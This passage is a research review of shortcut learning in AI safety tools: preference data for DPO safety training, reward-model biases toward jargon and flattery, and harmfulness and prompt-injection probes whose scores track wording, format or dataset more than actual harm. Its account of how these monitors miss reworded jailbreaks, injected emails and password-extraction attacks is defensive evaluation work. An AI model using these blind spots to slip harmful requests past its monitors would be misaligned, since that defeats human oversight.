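Pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. The same pattern appeared with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. The pattern is less clear when attack success is measured by keywords. On Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate based on GPT-4o's ratings was 0.53 for the pairs with GPT-4o responses and 0.10 for the self-generated pairs, but the keyword-based rates were 0.64 and 0.66. The ratings are probably more reliable, since a keyword check can miss a harmless reply that doesn't use a stock refusal.

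With prompts from UltraFeedback, average scores on general tasks hardly depended on how the pairs were built, but some individual scores changed more. Training Mistral-7B-v0.3 on GPT-4o's responses instead of the original pairs raised its TruthfulQA score from 0.39 to 0.50 and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.47 to 0.37.

Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to label responses as chosen or rejected, to see how easily the two could be told apart. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the classifier scored nearly all of them close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. With self-generated pairs, the scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped and the loss fell slowly.

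They then plotted attack success against the classifier's loss for all the models and types of pair. Attack success was high when the loss was very low, lowest at moderate losses, and somewhat higher again when the classifier could barely separate the responses. They argue that models learn superficial cues from easily separated pairs, while nearly inseparable pairs may differ too little in safety or have inconsistent labels. An auditor therefore shouldn't aim for a response-only score at chance, since safe and unsafe responses ought to differ.

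### What the experiment leaves open

Wang and colleagues tried to identify the cue by removing three possible cues from the pairs that compared human-chosen responses with the model's own. The attack success rate was 0.51 before any change.

- Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses gave 0.49.
- Removing stray formatting, such as list symbols and "User:" labels, gave 0.60.
- Keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 had rated both responses as equally relevant to the prompt gave 0.53.

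None of these controls fixed the problem. With 100 test requests, a rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so all three changes could be noise. The controls also leave most of the authorship cue in place. Word choice alone would probably have identified the author, as it did for Sun and colleagues' classifier. And the researchers didn't run the controls on the pairs with GPT-4o responses, where the separation was nearly perfect.

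The best evidence for an authorship effect comes from comparing two rows of the table, both of which use the responses that people chose in the original dataset. When the rejected response also comes from that dataset, the mean attack success rate is 0.26. When the rejected response comes from the model in training, so that authorship reveals the label, the rate is 0.57.

But this swap also changes what the labels mean. People compared the two original responses, but nobody checked that the human-chosen response was safer than the model's own. The models already had some safety training, so some of their responses were probably refusals, and marking those as rejected would teach a model to refuse less. The same applies to GPT-4o's responses. When a reward model picked the winner from a pool that included GPT-4o, the mean rate was only 0.22. That pool also mixes authors, but its labels are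 based on a judgement of each response. Wang and colleagues describe variants in which a reward model picks between GPT-4o's response and the model's own. Results for these variants would help separate the explanations, but they are missing from the full table of safety results.

The difference between GPT-4o's writing and the model's own may also matter. DPO has to raise the probability of text that the model would rarely write, which could disturb its earlier safety training even if every label were correct.

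A cleaner test would use correctly labeled pairs from the same two authors, with GPT-4o's response the safer one in half of them, so that authorship no longer predicts the label. If a model trained on these pairs became much safer than one trained on the usual GPT-4o pairs, either the authorship cue or wrong labels in the usual pairs would explain the difference. Training on another set of correctly labeled pairs, in which GPT-4o's response is always the safer one, would show which.

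Authorship can still affect the labels when a reward model chooses the preferred response. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models favour text from the language model they were built on, or from its family, slightly more than other reward models do. Models trained on Tulu preference data also favoured Tulu's responses more than models trained on another collection did. An author audit is therefore worth running on any pool of responses with several authors, especially because a probe trained on the resulting data can learn to detect who wrote a text.

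### Flattery, lists and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models use five such cues: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user (*sycophancy*) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and made pairs of responses meant to differ only in that feature. In one pair, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" in the plain response and facilitates "hemodynamic homeostasis" in the one with jargon.

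When a language model rewrites a response to change one feature, it may also change others, such as the general tone. One study therefore had the model rewrite each response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Because the model wrote both versions, the effects of its writing habits should largely cancel out.

Three people judged each pair. The *skew* is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and the *miscalibration rate* is how often its choice differs from the human majority. The miscalibration rate averaged 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness, it was above 50% for four reward models trained on the Skywork collection.

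A high skew is not always a fault. The models preferred structured responses in 89.5% of cases, about the same rate as people, and miscalibration for structure was the lowest of the five features at about 15%. With flattery, language models used as judges did worse than reward models, preferring the flattering response 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

In 2,500 of the Skywork pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often people had chosen a response with each feature over one without it. People chose the response with structure 65.5% of the time and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn small imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

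The size of this amplification is uncertain because the rewritten pairs differ in little else. Suppose that a reward model scores responses by 10 × usefulness + 0.1 × jargon. Usefulness nearly always determines which response scores higher on ordinary pairs, but when usefulness is equal, jargon always does, and the skew is 100%. The test shows the direction of a preference well, but researchers also need the size of the score difference to find out how often the preference changes a decision.

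To repair the models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The chosen response stayed the same, so the new pairs taught the models to disfavour the feature. The researchers also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

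Miscalibration fell most for vagueness (by 22.8 points) and jargon (by 17.1), and by 3.4 points for length. It rose for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so training against them overshot. The new pairs also contain an authorship cue, because GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response. Rewriting the chosen response too, without adding the feature, would remove most of this cue.

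### Training against unknown artifacts

Repairing one feature at a time requires a list of features, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to do without in *RRM* (robust reward model). They assume that a preference can depend on a contextual signal S, which is how well each response serves the prompt, and on an artifact A, which depends only on the two responses. If S and A always agree in the training data, ordinary training cannot show which one determines the label. In their training data, about 60% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones.

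Their solution is to reuse responses with the wrong prompts. For the red-wine question, they take its two responses and add four more, from two unrelated prompts. This gives 14 new comparisons:

- Each of the two on-topic responses beats each of the four off-topic ones, which makes eight.
- Any two of the four off-topic responses tie, which makes six.

Across the whole dataset, each response is chosen four times under its own prompt and rejected four times under other prompts, so a response-only scorer has no basis for predicting the winners.

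With 700,000 original pairs, this method would produce 9.8 million new ones. The researchers scored half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those for which the model's probability was off by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million examples. Subtracting the original pairs leaves about 1.7 million, so the researchers kept about 35% of the 4.9 million comparisons they scored. The ordinary model evidently often gave one response a clearly higher probability when the two should have tied, or gave the on-topic response too low a probability.

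Retraining raised the average score on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%:

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary reward model | Robust reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in reasoning (here, maths and code). They also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses. When the two reward models then selected the best of 8 or 64 responses, the robust one chose responses with the phrase less often.

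The reward models also guided the training of language models. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate was 33.46% with the ordinary reward model and 52.49% with the robust one. Average response length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. But ODIN, an earlier method that removes only the effect of length, reached 48.29%, so controlling length alone would have produced most of the gain. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only slightly, to 51.73%.

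Liu and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that training on this data removes the influence of the artifact A on the preference. Without those assumptions, a model could fit all the new examples and still use the artifact. It would pick the on-topic response if there is only one, call a tie if there are none, and pick the longer response if both are on topic. The original pairs remain in the data and reward this preference for length, because longer responses win more often in them. The planted-phrase test is better evidence that the method helps in practice.

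The ties also treat all prompt-independent quality as an artifact, which discourages every prompt-independent cue, including any that are legitimate. For example, a rude off-topic reply counts as equal to a polite off-topic one, although most people would prefer the polite one.

In later work, Mao and colleagues split a reward into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part without training extra models, and use the prompt-free part to decide which training pairs to prioritise. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the response. They use the decoder's error as an extra training signal to make the reward depend more on what the user asked for. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* aims to remove several biases together, including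 those that a linear correlation would miss.

### A test that needs the prompt

A benchmark can also be designed so that the prompt is needed to identify the best response. Each of the 1,097 items in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has four responses to the same basic request, written in different styles. Each response is the best of the four for one prompt, which is written in three wordings, so an item has 12 prompts. In one item, the request is to explain what armed robbery is. A terse, formal response fits a prompt for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one fits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

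Suppose that a scorer ignores the prompt and has no ties. It ranks the four responses in the same order every time, and its results follow from the protocol:

- In *pairwise accuracy*, the scorer has to rank the right response above each of the other three. Any two responses, A and B, meet once under a prompt for A and once under a prompt for B. The scorer gets one right and one wrong, for a total of 50%.
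- In *best-of-four accuracy*, the right response has to come first. The scorer's favourite is right for one prompt in four, so it gets 25%.
- *Ranking consistency* is how often the order stays the same across all three wordings of a prompt. The scorer gets 100%.

These figures hold for every item, regardless of how well the scorer judges responses. A scorer that ranks at random also has expected values of 50% and 25%, but its consistency would be only (1/24)², or about 0.2%, because four responses have 24 possible orders. High consistency is therefore a good sign only if accuracy is well above the response-only level.

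| Scorer | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-only, derived | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rating one response at a time | 43.77% | 20.02% | Not compared here |

The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested clearly use the prompt, but they reach only about 70% pairwise accuracy, where chance is 50%, and about 50% accuracy in choosing the best of four responses, where chance is 25%. Qwen2.5-7B did worse than a scorer that ignores the prompt. Ties may be the reason, since the benchmark counts them as errors and a model that rates responses separately can easily give two responses the same rating.

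A scorer could pass this test without judging quality well, for example by matching formal prompts with formal responses. Language models wrote the prompts after seeing all four responses, so a prompt may share words or tone with the chosen response. A response-only audit can't detect this shortcut because it ignores the prompt, so the benchmark also needs a baseline that scores each response by its similarity to the prompt.

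## Harmfulness probes compared with word counts

An auditor can't hide half of a request such as "How do I make a bomb?", so the usual baseline for a harmfulness probe is a word-count classifier. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes with *n-grams*, which here are single words or sequences of two or three words. Its score for a prompt is

log(P(malicious) / P(benign)) + Σ_w n_w · log(P(w | malicious) / P(w | benign)),

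and a positive score means malicious. Here n_w is the number of times the n-gram w occurs in the prompt, and P(w | malicious) is w's share of all the n-grams in the malicious training prompts. If "bomb" is 40 times as common in malicious prompts as in benign ones, each "bomb" adds log 40, or about 3.7, whether the prompt asks how to build one or when the police last defused one.

### Similar scores on easy data

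Wang and colleagues first used the common pairing of one malicious dataset with one benign dataset, such as AdvBench with Alpaca (a collection of everyday instructions), and kept 20% of the prompts for testing. Probes on the last token's activations were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that the probes may also rely on surface patterns.

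The near-tie between probes and word counts shows that vocabulary is enough to label these datasets, but the probes may still use something else. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that final punctuation alone nearly separates AdvBench from Alpaca, and so stripped it from every prompt. Word counts usually leave out punctuation, so this pair of datasets probably has at least two separate shortcuts, vocabulary and final punctuation. A probe with 99% accuracy could be using any mix of these and harm.

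Probes for attacks on computer-using agents can have the same problem. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe that almost perfectly detected attacks placed visibly on the agent's screen. A baseline using only four metadata values and a comparison with control overlays that looked like the attacks showed that the probe could have reached that score just by detecting overlaid text.

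The naive Bayes comparison would be more informative about the probes if it also covered unfamiliar datasets. If both classifiers missed the same harmful prompts there, it would be much more plausible that both rely on words.

### Low recall on unseen harmful prompts

Wang and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar data. They trained them on Alpaca plus one of two sets of harmful questions, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench and harmless ones from Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions. The two training combinations, two harmful test sets and seven language models gave 28 detection rates for harmful prompts. These ranged from 0% to 43.4%, and 23 of them were below 30%.

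The paper reports these figures as accuracy. When every prompt in a test set is harmful, accuracy is the same as recall at the threshold set during training, and recall can be low for two reasons.

- In a *threshold shift*, the ranking is still good but the scores have moved. Suppose the threshold is 0, three harmful prompts score −1, −0.5 and −0.2, and three harmless ones score −4, −3 and −2. Recall is 0%, but the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of −1.5 would separate the groups perfectly.
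- In a *ranking failure*, no threshold works well. If the harmful prompts score −4, −2 and −1 and the harmless ones −3, −2.5 and −0.5, recall is also 0%, but the AUROC is 4/9.

An operator can correct a threshold shift with a small labelled sample of the new data, while fixing a ranking failure requires a better probe. A threshold shift can still be serious, because operators can't collect samples of attacks that haven't been invented yet.

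Wang and colleagues give no AUROC for these tests, but the Dolly results allow a rough estimate. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ((z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is its inverse. The last column applies this to AdvBench and Dolly:

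| Probed model | Harmful training set | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% | 0.23 |
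| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% | 0.24 |

In 14 of the 28 results, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. Lowering all the new scores equally would not cause this if the probe still generally ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, so the ranking probably got worse too. But the AUROC estimates depend heavily on the assumed normal curves. Without that assumption, a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f imply only that the AUROC is between r(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − r), or between 0.36 and 0.92 for the first row.

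David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoid this uncertainty by ranking each dataset's harmful prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts, which gives an AUROC even for datasets that contain only harmful prompts. On HarmBench, which they left out of training, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.81. The score rose to 0.91 when they followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input. Their probe used different training data and an earlier layer than Wang and colleagues' probe, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a linear probe can evidently rank HarmBench prompts above benign ones fairly well.

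Llorente-Saguer also found that directions fitted to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. The test set included HarmBench, another harmful dataset and some harmless prompts with alarming words. It also contained additional AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, which probably raised the average AUROC. At a 1% false-positive rate, average recall was 79.7%.

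### "How to make a bread"

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy fell from 98.6–100% on the original data, depending on the model and datasets, to between 8% and 37% on the cleaned prompts.

The cleaned prompts are harmless, so their correct label is benign. An accuracy of 8% therefore means that the probe wrongly flagged 92% of them as harmful.

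This test is better evidence than the tie with naive Bayes because it changes the prompts and measures how the probe responds. Phrasing outweighs harm in the probes' scores for most of these prompts, as with the reversed cue in the earlier algebra. This is expected, because prompts phrased like AdvBench's were always malicious in the training data. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the cleaned prompts, at roughly 23–30%, so changing the type of classifier doesn't solve the problem.

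However, the result doesn't show that the probes ignore harm. Every original prompt could score higher than its cleaned version while both stay above the threshold. An AUROC for original against cleaned prompts would show whether the probe scores separate them. Wang and colleagues instead plot the activations in two dimensions, where the original and cleaned prompts overlap. Such a plot shows only the directions in which activations vary most, and harm may be represented along a different direction.

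Some of the cleaned prompts may also still look suspicious. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look similar, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. They also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were malicious, and the models were right on 96.5–100% of the prompts in two harmful and two harmless datasets. Asking the same question about the cleaned prompts would have shown how many of them read as harmless.

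In a follow-up, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts. Accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%, so the original phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. The follow-up did not include harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way as a control. If paraphrasing lowers the scores of harmful and harmless prompts alike, it will fix the false alarms but also let harmful requests through.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

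The cleaned prompts keep the phrasing of harmful requests and remove the alarming words. XSTest does roughly the reverse. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts that contain words common in unsafe ones. The prompts come in ten types with 25 examples each, including:

- words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?")
- figures of speech (making one's wife "explode with laughter")
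- harmless targets (the best way to gut a fish)
- harmless settings (building a weapon in Minecraft).

Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by making small edits to the safe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". They built the suite to find chat models that refuse too much. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. They attribute these refusals to *lexical overfitting*, or excessive sensitivity to particular words.

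Wang and colleagues' probes had false-positive rates of 40–80% on the safe prompts. A likely cause is the probes' training data, since a dataset of everyday instructions gives a probe few chances to learn that "kill" can be harmless. The probes could also be detecting that the language models themselves mistake these prompts for dangerous ones, but that seems unlikely to be the main cause. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-70B already answered nearly all 250 safe prompts properly, and Wang and colleagues used newer models.

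These false-positive rates also come from a single threshold. Without scores for XSTest's unsafe prompts, it is unclear whether the probes rank "kill a person" above "kill a Python process".

### Removing the key words

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the AUROC of probes on several language models from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper describes such probes as "sophisticated keyword counters".

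An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe's ranking is reversed. Flipping the sign of every score would raise the AUROC above 0.90, while a probe that had lost all its information would score about 0.5. Something in the remaining text therefore still separates the two groups, and the probe responds to it in the wrong direction. On prompts without keywords, a pure keyword counter would have an AUROC of 0.5, because it would give them all the same score and ties count as half.

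A probe can learn such a wrong-way response without any loss of accuracy in training. Suppose its score is 4K − L, where K is 1 if the prompt contains an alarming word and L is 1 if it asks for detailed steps. If every harmful prompt has both features and every harmless prompt has neither, the harmful prompts score 3 and the harmless ones 0, for an AUROC of 1. Removing the alarming words lowers the harmful prompts' score to −1 and leaves the harmless ones at 0, so the AUROC falls to 0.

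The deletions themselves could also cause the reversal. If harmful prompts lose more words than harmless ones, they end up shorter or less grammatical, and the probe may give low scores to such text. Deleting the same number of random words from each prompt would test this.

For directions found without labels, Llorente-Saguer replaces any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, which is reasonable because the sign of such a direction is arbitrary. Applying the same correction to a trained probe would hide a reversal, because an AUROC of 0.10 would be reported as 0.90.

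Removing revealing text reduced probe performance less in three other settings. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, and found that their AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points.

### Pairs with the same vocabulary

*The Illusion of Intent* also introduces a test that leaves the prompts intact and compares harmful and harmless ones that share their vocabulary but differ in intent. An example might be "How do I stop my neighbour stealing parcels?" and "How do I steal parcels without my neighbour stopping me?" A classifier that counts single words would have to give equal scores to two prompts with exactly the same words, so a probe that reliably ranked the harmful one higher would be using word order or meaning.

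Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these prompts. The paper therefore proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a probe on matched pairs. In a small pilot, this made probes substantially more robust to same-vocabulary prompts. The next step would be to test them on pairs from a different source, because a probe can learn how a particular writer turns harmful prompts into harmless ones.

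### Training on XSTest and testing elsewhere

XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts share many alarming words, so they can serve as training data of this kind. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, published in October 2026, Marios Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest for four base models. He mainly tested whether a probe still works on later models built from the same base model, but he also compared the probes with text classifiers.

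Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups, each containing one or two types of safe prompt and the matching unsafe ones. The classifiers trained on seven groups and were tested on the eighth, so a probe tested on figures of speech had seen none in training. The average AUROC was 0.878–0.931 for the probes and 0.728 for the best text classifier. Single words gave 0.679, and prompt length gave 0.508, which is close to chance. On average, the probe beat the best text classifier in every group for all four models.

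This is good evidence that the probes use more than word counts. The size of their lead over the word-count classifier is harder to interpret, because the classifier's 450 short training prompts cover very little vocabulary. If "gutting" appears only in the test group, the classifier can't use it, whereas the language model learned its meaning in pretraining. A baseline using sentence embeddings would show how much of the lead comes from such general knowledge.

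Tsatsos then trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on prompts from OR-Bench. To build OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had a language model write toxic prompts and rewrite each one into five meant to sound risky but be safe. Three other models voted on whether the rewrites were safe. The "hard" subset contains 1,319 safe prompts that several leading models refused. Tsatsos compared these with 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench and 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca.

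| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on XSTest | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| AUROC on OR-Bench, toxic against hard | 0.747 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.840 |
| Toxic prompts flagged | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Hard but safe prompts flagged | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |
| Alpaca prompts flagged | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |

The text classifier scored 0.640 on OR-Bench, so the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's and the text classifier's 95% intervals overlap. The probes rarely flagged everyday instructions, but they flagged 29–42% of the safe prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

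Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, because the labels in the hard subset are uncertain. In a comparison with expert labels, Cui and colleagues' voting models labelled 16% of toxic prompts safe and 4% of safe prompts toxic. They estimate that if a tenth of the candidates are toxic, 1.8% of the prompts that pass are toxic. In a collection of 80,000, that would be 1,440 prompts. Other models tend to refuse these prompts, and prompts were selected for the hard subset because models refused them. Unless later checks removed them, mislabelled prompts could make up a substantial share of the subset's 1,319 prompts.

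### The same prompts with a different comparison

The OR-Bench results also show a clear threshold shift. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, which is as bad as many of Wang and colleagues' results. Yet the AUROC for the same toxic prompts against Alpaca was between 0.944 and 0.998, so the probes ranked the toxic prompts above Alpaca's almost perfectly, and the threshold was too high. Overfitting may be partly responsible, since the probes were trained on all of XSTest and an overfitted classifier tends to give its training examples more extreme scores than new ones.

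Against the hard prompts, the AUROC for these toxic prompts was only 0.669–0.840, which moving the threshold can't improve. Whether a probe seems to have a threshold problem or a ranking problem therefore depends on which harmless prompts are used. The ranking looks good against everyday instructions, which are most of what a monitor would see. The hard prompts test whether the probe can distinguish harmful prompts from ones that only look harmful.

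Changing the language model can also shift the threshold. Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to "distilled" versions of the four models, which DeepSeek had trained further on another model's reasoning. On OR-Bench, the AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, but the share of hard prompts flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%. Checking only the AUROC would have missed most of that change.

### What the three studies support together

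*False Sense of Security* and *The Illusion of Intent* show that a harmfulness probe's score can depend mostly on wording. Rephrasing harmless prompts removed most of the false positives, and removing key words reversed a perfect ranking. High accuracy on one malicious dataset paired with one benign dataset is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harm.

Tsatsos's XSTest results are evidence that probes can do more than count words, and neither study shows otherwise. What a probe learns depends partly on the harmless prompts in its training data. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on everyday instructions, flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Tsatsos's probes, trained on safe prompts with alarming words, flagged 29–42% of the hard safe prompts in OR-Bench. The test prompts and models differ, so this is only weak evidence that training on alarming but safe prompts helps. A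 direct test would be to train both kinds of probe on the same model, compare them on OR-Bench, and report AUROC separately for everyday and alarming harmless prompts.

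## Probes that recognise the dataset, the format or the author

A harmfulness probe trained on one malicious and one benign dataset can learn how the prompts in each are phrased. Merging many datasets keeps any single writer's phrasing from standing for harm, but the probe can still perform worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. Fomin merged 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harm, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract a secret password, and *indirect prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, a table or a tool's output for an AI agent to read. The probe's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 on a random split to 0.912 on datasets left out of training.

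### Datasets with only one label

Fomin combined two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 datasets for most tests. Eleven of these have only one label, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the dataset. Based on the published counts, a classifier that scored each prompt only by the share of its dataset that is malicious would label 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUROC of 0.974. The probe's AUROC of 0.996 is only slightly higher, so it is weak evidence that the probe detects attacks.

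The probe could use this shortcut only if the activations reveal the dataset, and Fomin's dataset classifier was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations. Its 96.6% accuracy, mentioned earlier, came from the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, with each ideally standing for a single concept. Harmfulness alone helps only a little in identifying the dataset, since a classifier given only whether a prompt was malicious could be right at most 23% of the time.

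Some cues are easy to find by reading the prompts. Mosscap, a collection of password attacks, and LLMail, a collection of injected emails, contain only malicious prompts. Every Mosscap prompt follows the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE", and every LLMail prompt has the labels "Subject:" and "Body:".

### What leaving a dataset out measures

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on the same dataset with one trained on all the others:

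| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (attempts to override instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

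A probe trained without Enron flags 17% of ordinary business emails, probably because most of the emails left in its training data contain attacks. The probe can then learn to treat email formatting as a sign of an attack.

Results on the Jayavibhav dataset show that dataset identity can't be the whole explanation. Half of its prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset gives only 50% accuracy, yet leaving it out lowered the probe's score by 25 points. The probe must have learned something about how that dataset's malicious prompts differ from its benign ones. This could be another artifact, a kind of attack that the other datasets lack, or a different definition of malicious. The average loss across five mixed datasets was 12.5 points.

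The AUROC of 0.912 also needs care because it pools the scores of 17 probes, each trained without a different dataset. Fomin pooled them because a dataset with one label has no AUROC of its own. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks prompts well. The scores did shift a lot, with the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranging from 0.01 to 0.73, compared with the default of 0.5. David and Fomin's shared pool of benign prompts avoids the one-label problem, though differences between the probes can still affect the absolute scores.

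A left-out dataset may also closely resemble one that is still in the training data. Fomin's probe detected 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when the two datasets were left out one at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out together. Exact copies of prompts shared between the benign datasets make up 10.5% of the collection, so leaving out one benign dataset doesn't make all of its prompts new to the probe.

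The choice of datasets matters more than the choice of probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across left-out datasets, compared with about one point across random splits. The average over 29 datasets therefore has a standard error of about five points, so an auditor should compare two probes dataset by dataset rather than by their averages. Results for one dataset also don't carry over between language models. Fomin's probe detected 98.9% of the tool-based attacks in InjecAgent on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

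### Coefficient retention

Leaving out datasets can also show which features a probe needs a particular dataset for. Fomin trained a linear probe on the sparse autoencoder's features and gave each feature j a *retention score*:

r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

Here w_j is the feature's weight when the probe trains on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without Enron, 1.8 without HarmBench and 0.1 without Mosscap. Its retention is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05, because almost all of its weight depends on Mosscap. A score near 1 means the weight doesn't depend much on any single dataset.

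Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 28. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so anyone who checked only those frequencies would have taken them for real signs of an attack.

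Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is an artifact, though. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts and contains nearly all the password attacks in the collection. A feature that detects requests for a password would lose its weight without Mosscap, even though it is a good sign of this attack. The score can also miss artifacts. If several malicious datasets share an incidental pattern, such as prompts that open with a command, the feature keeps its weight when any one of them is removed.

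The 14 shortcuts don't explain the drop in AUROC either. Deleting all of them changed the average AUROC on left-out mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the drop, and uses retention mainly to give dataset-dependent features less weight when explaining why the probe flagged a prompt.

### Standard fixes

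Fomin tried seven ways to make the probe less dependent on the dataset. The last column gives the change in the overall result on left-out datasets.

| Fix | What it does | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Penalises features from which a second classifier can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
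| Weighting by dataset size | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by size | Reduces the influence of large datasets | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack type | Gives every type of attack the same weight | −0.8 |
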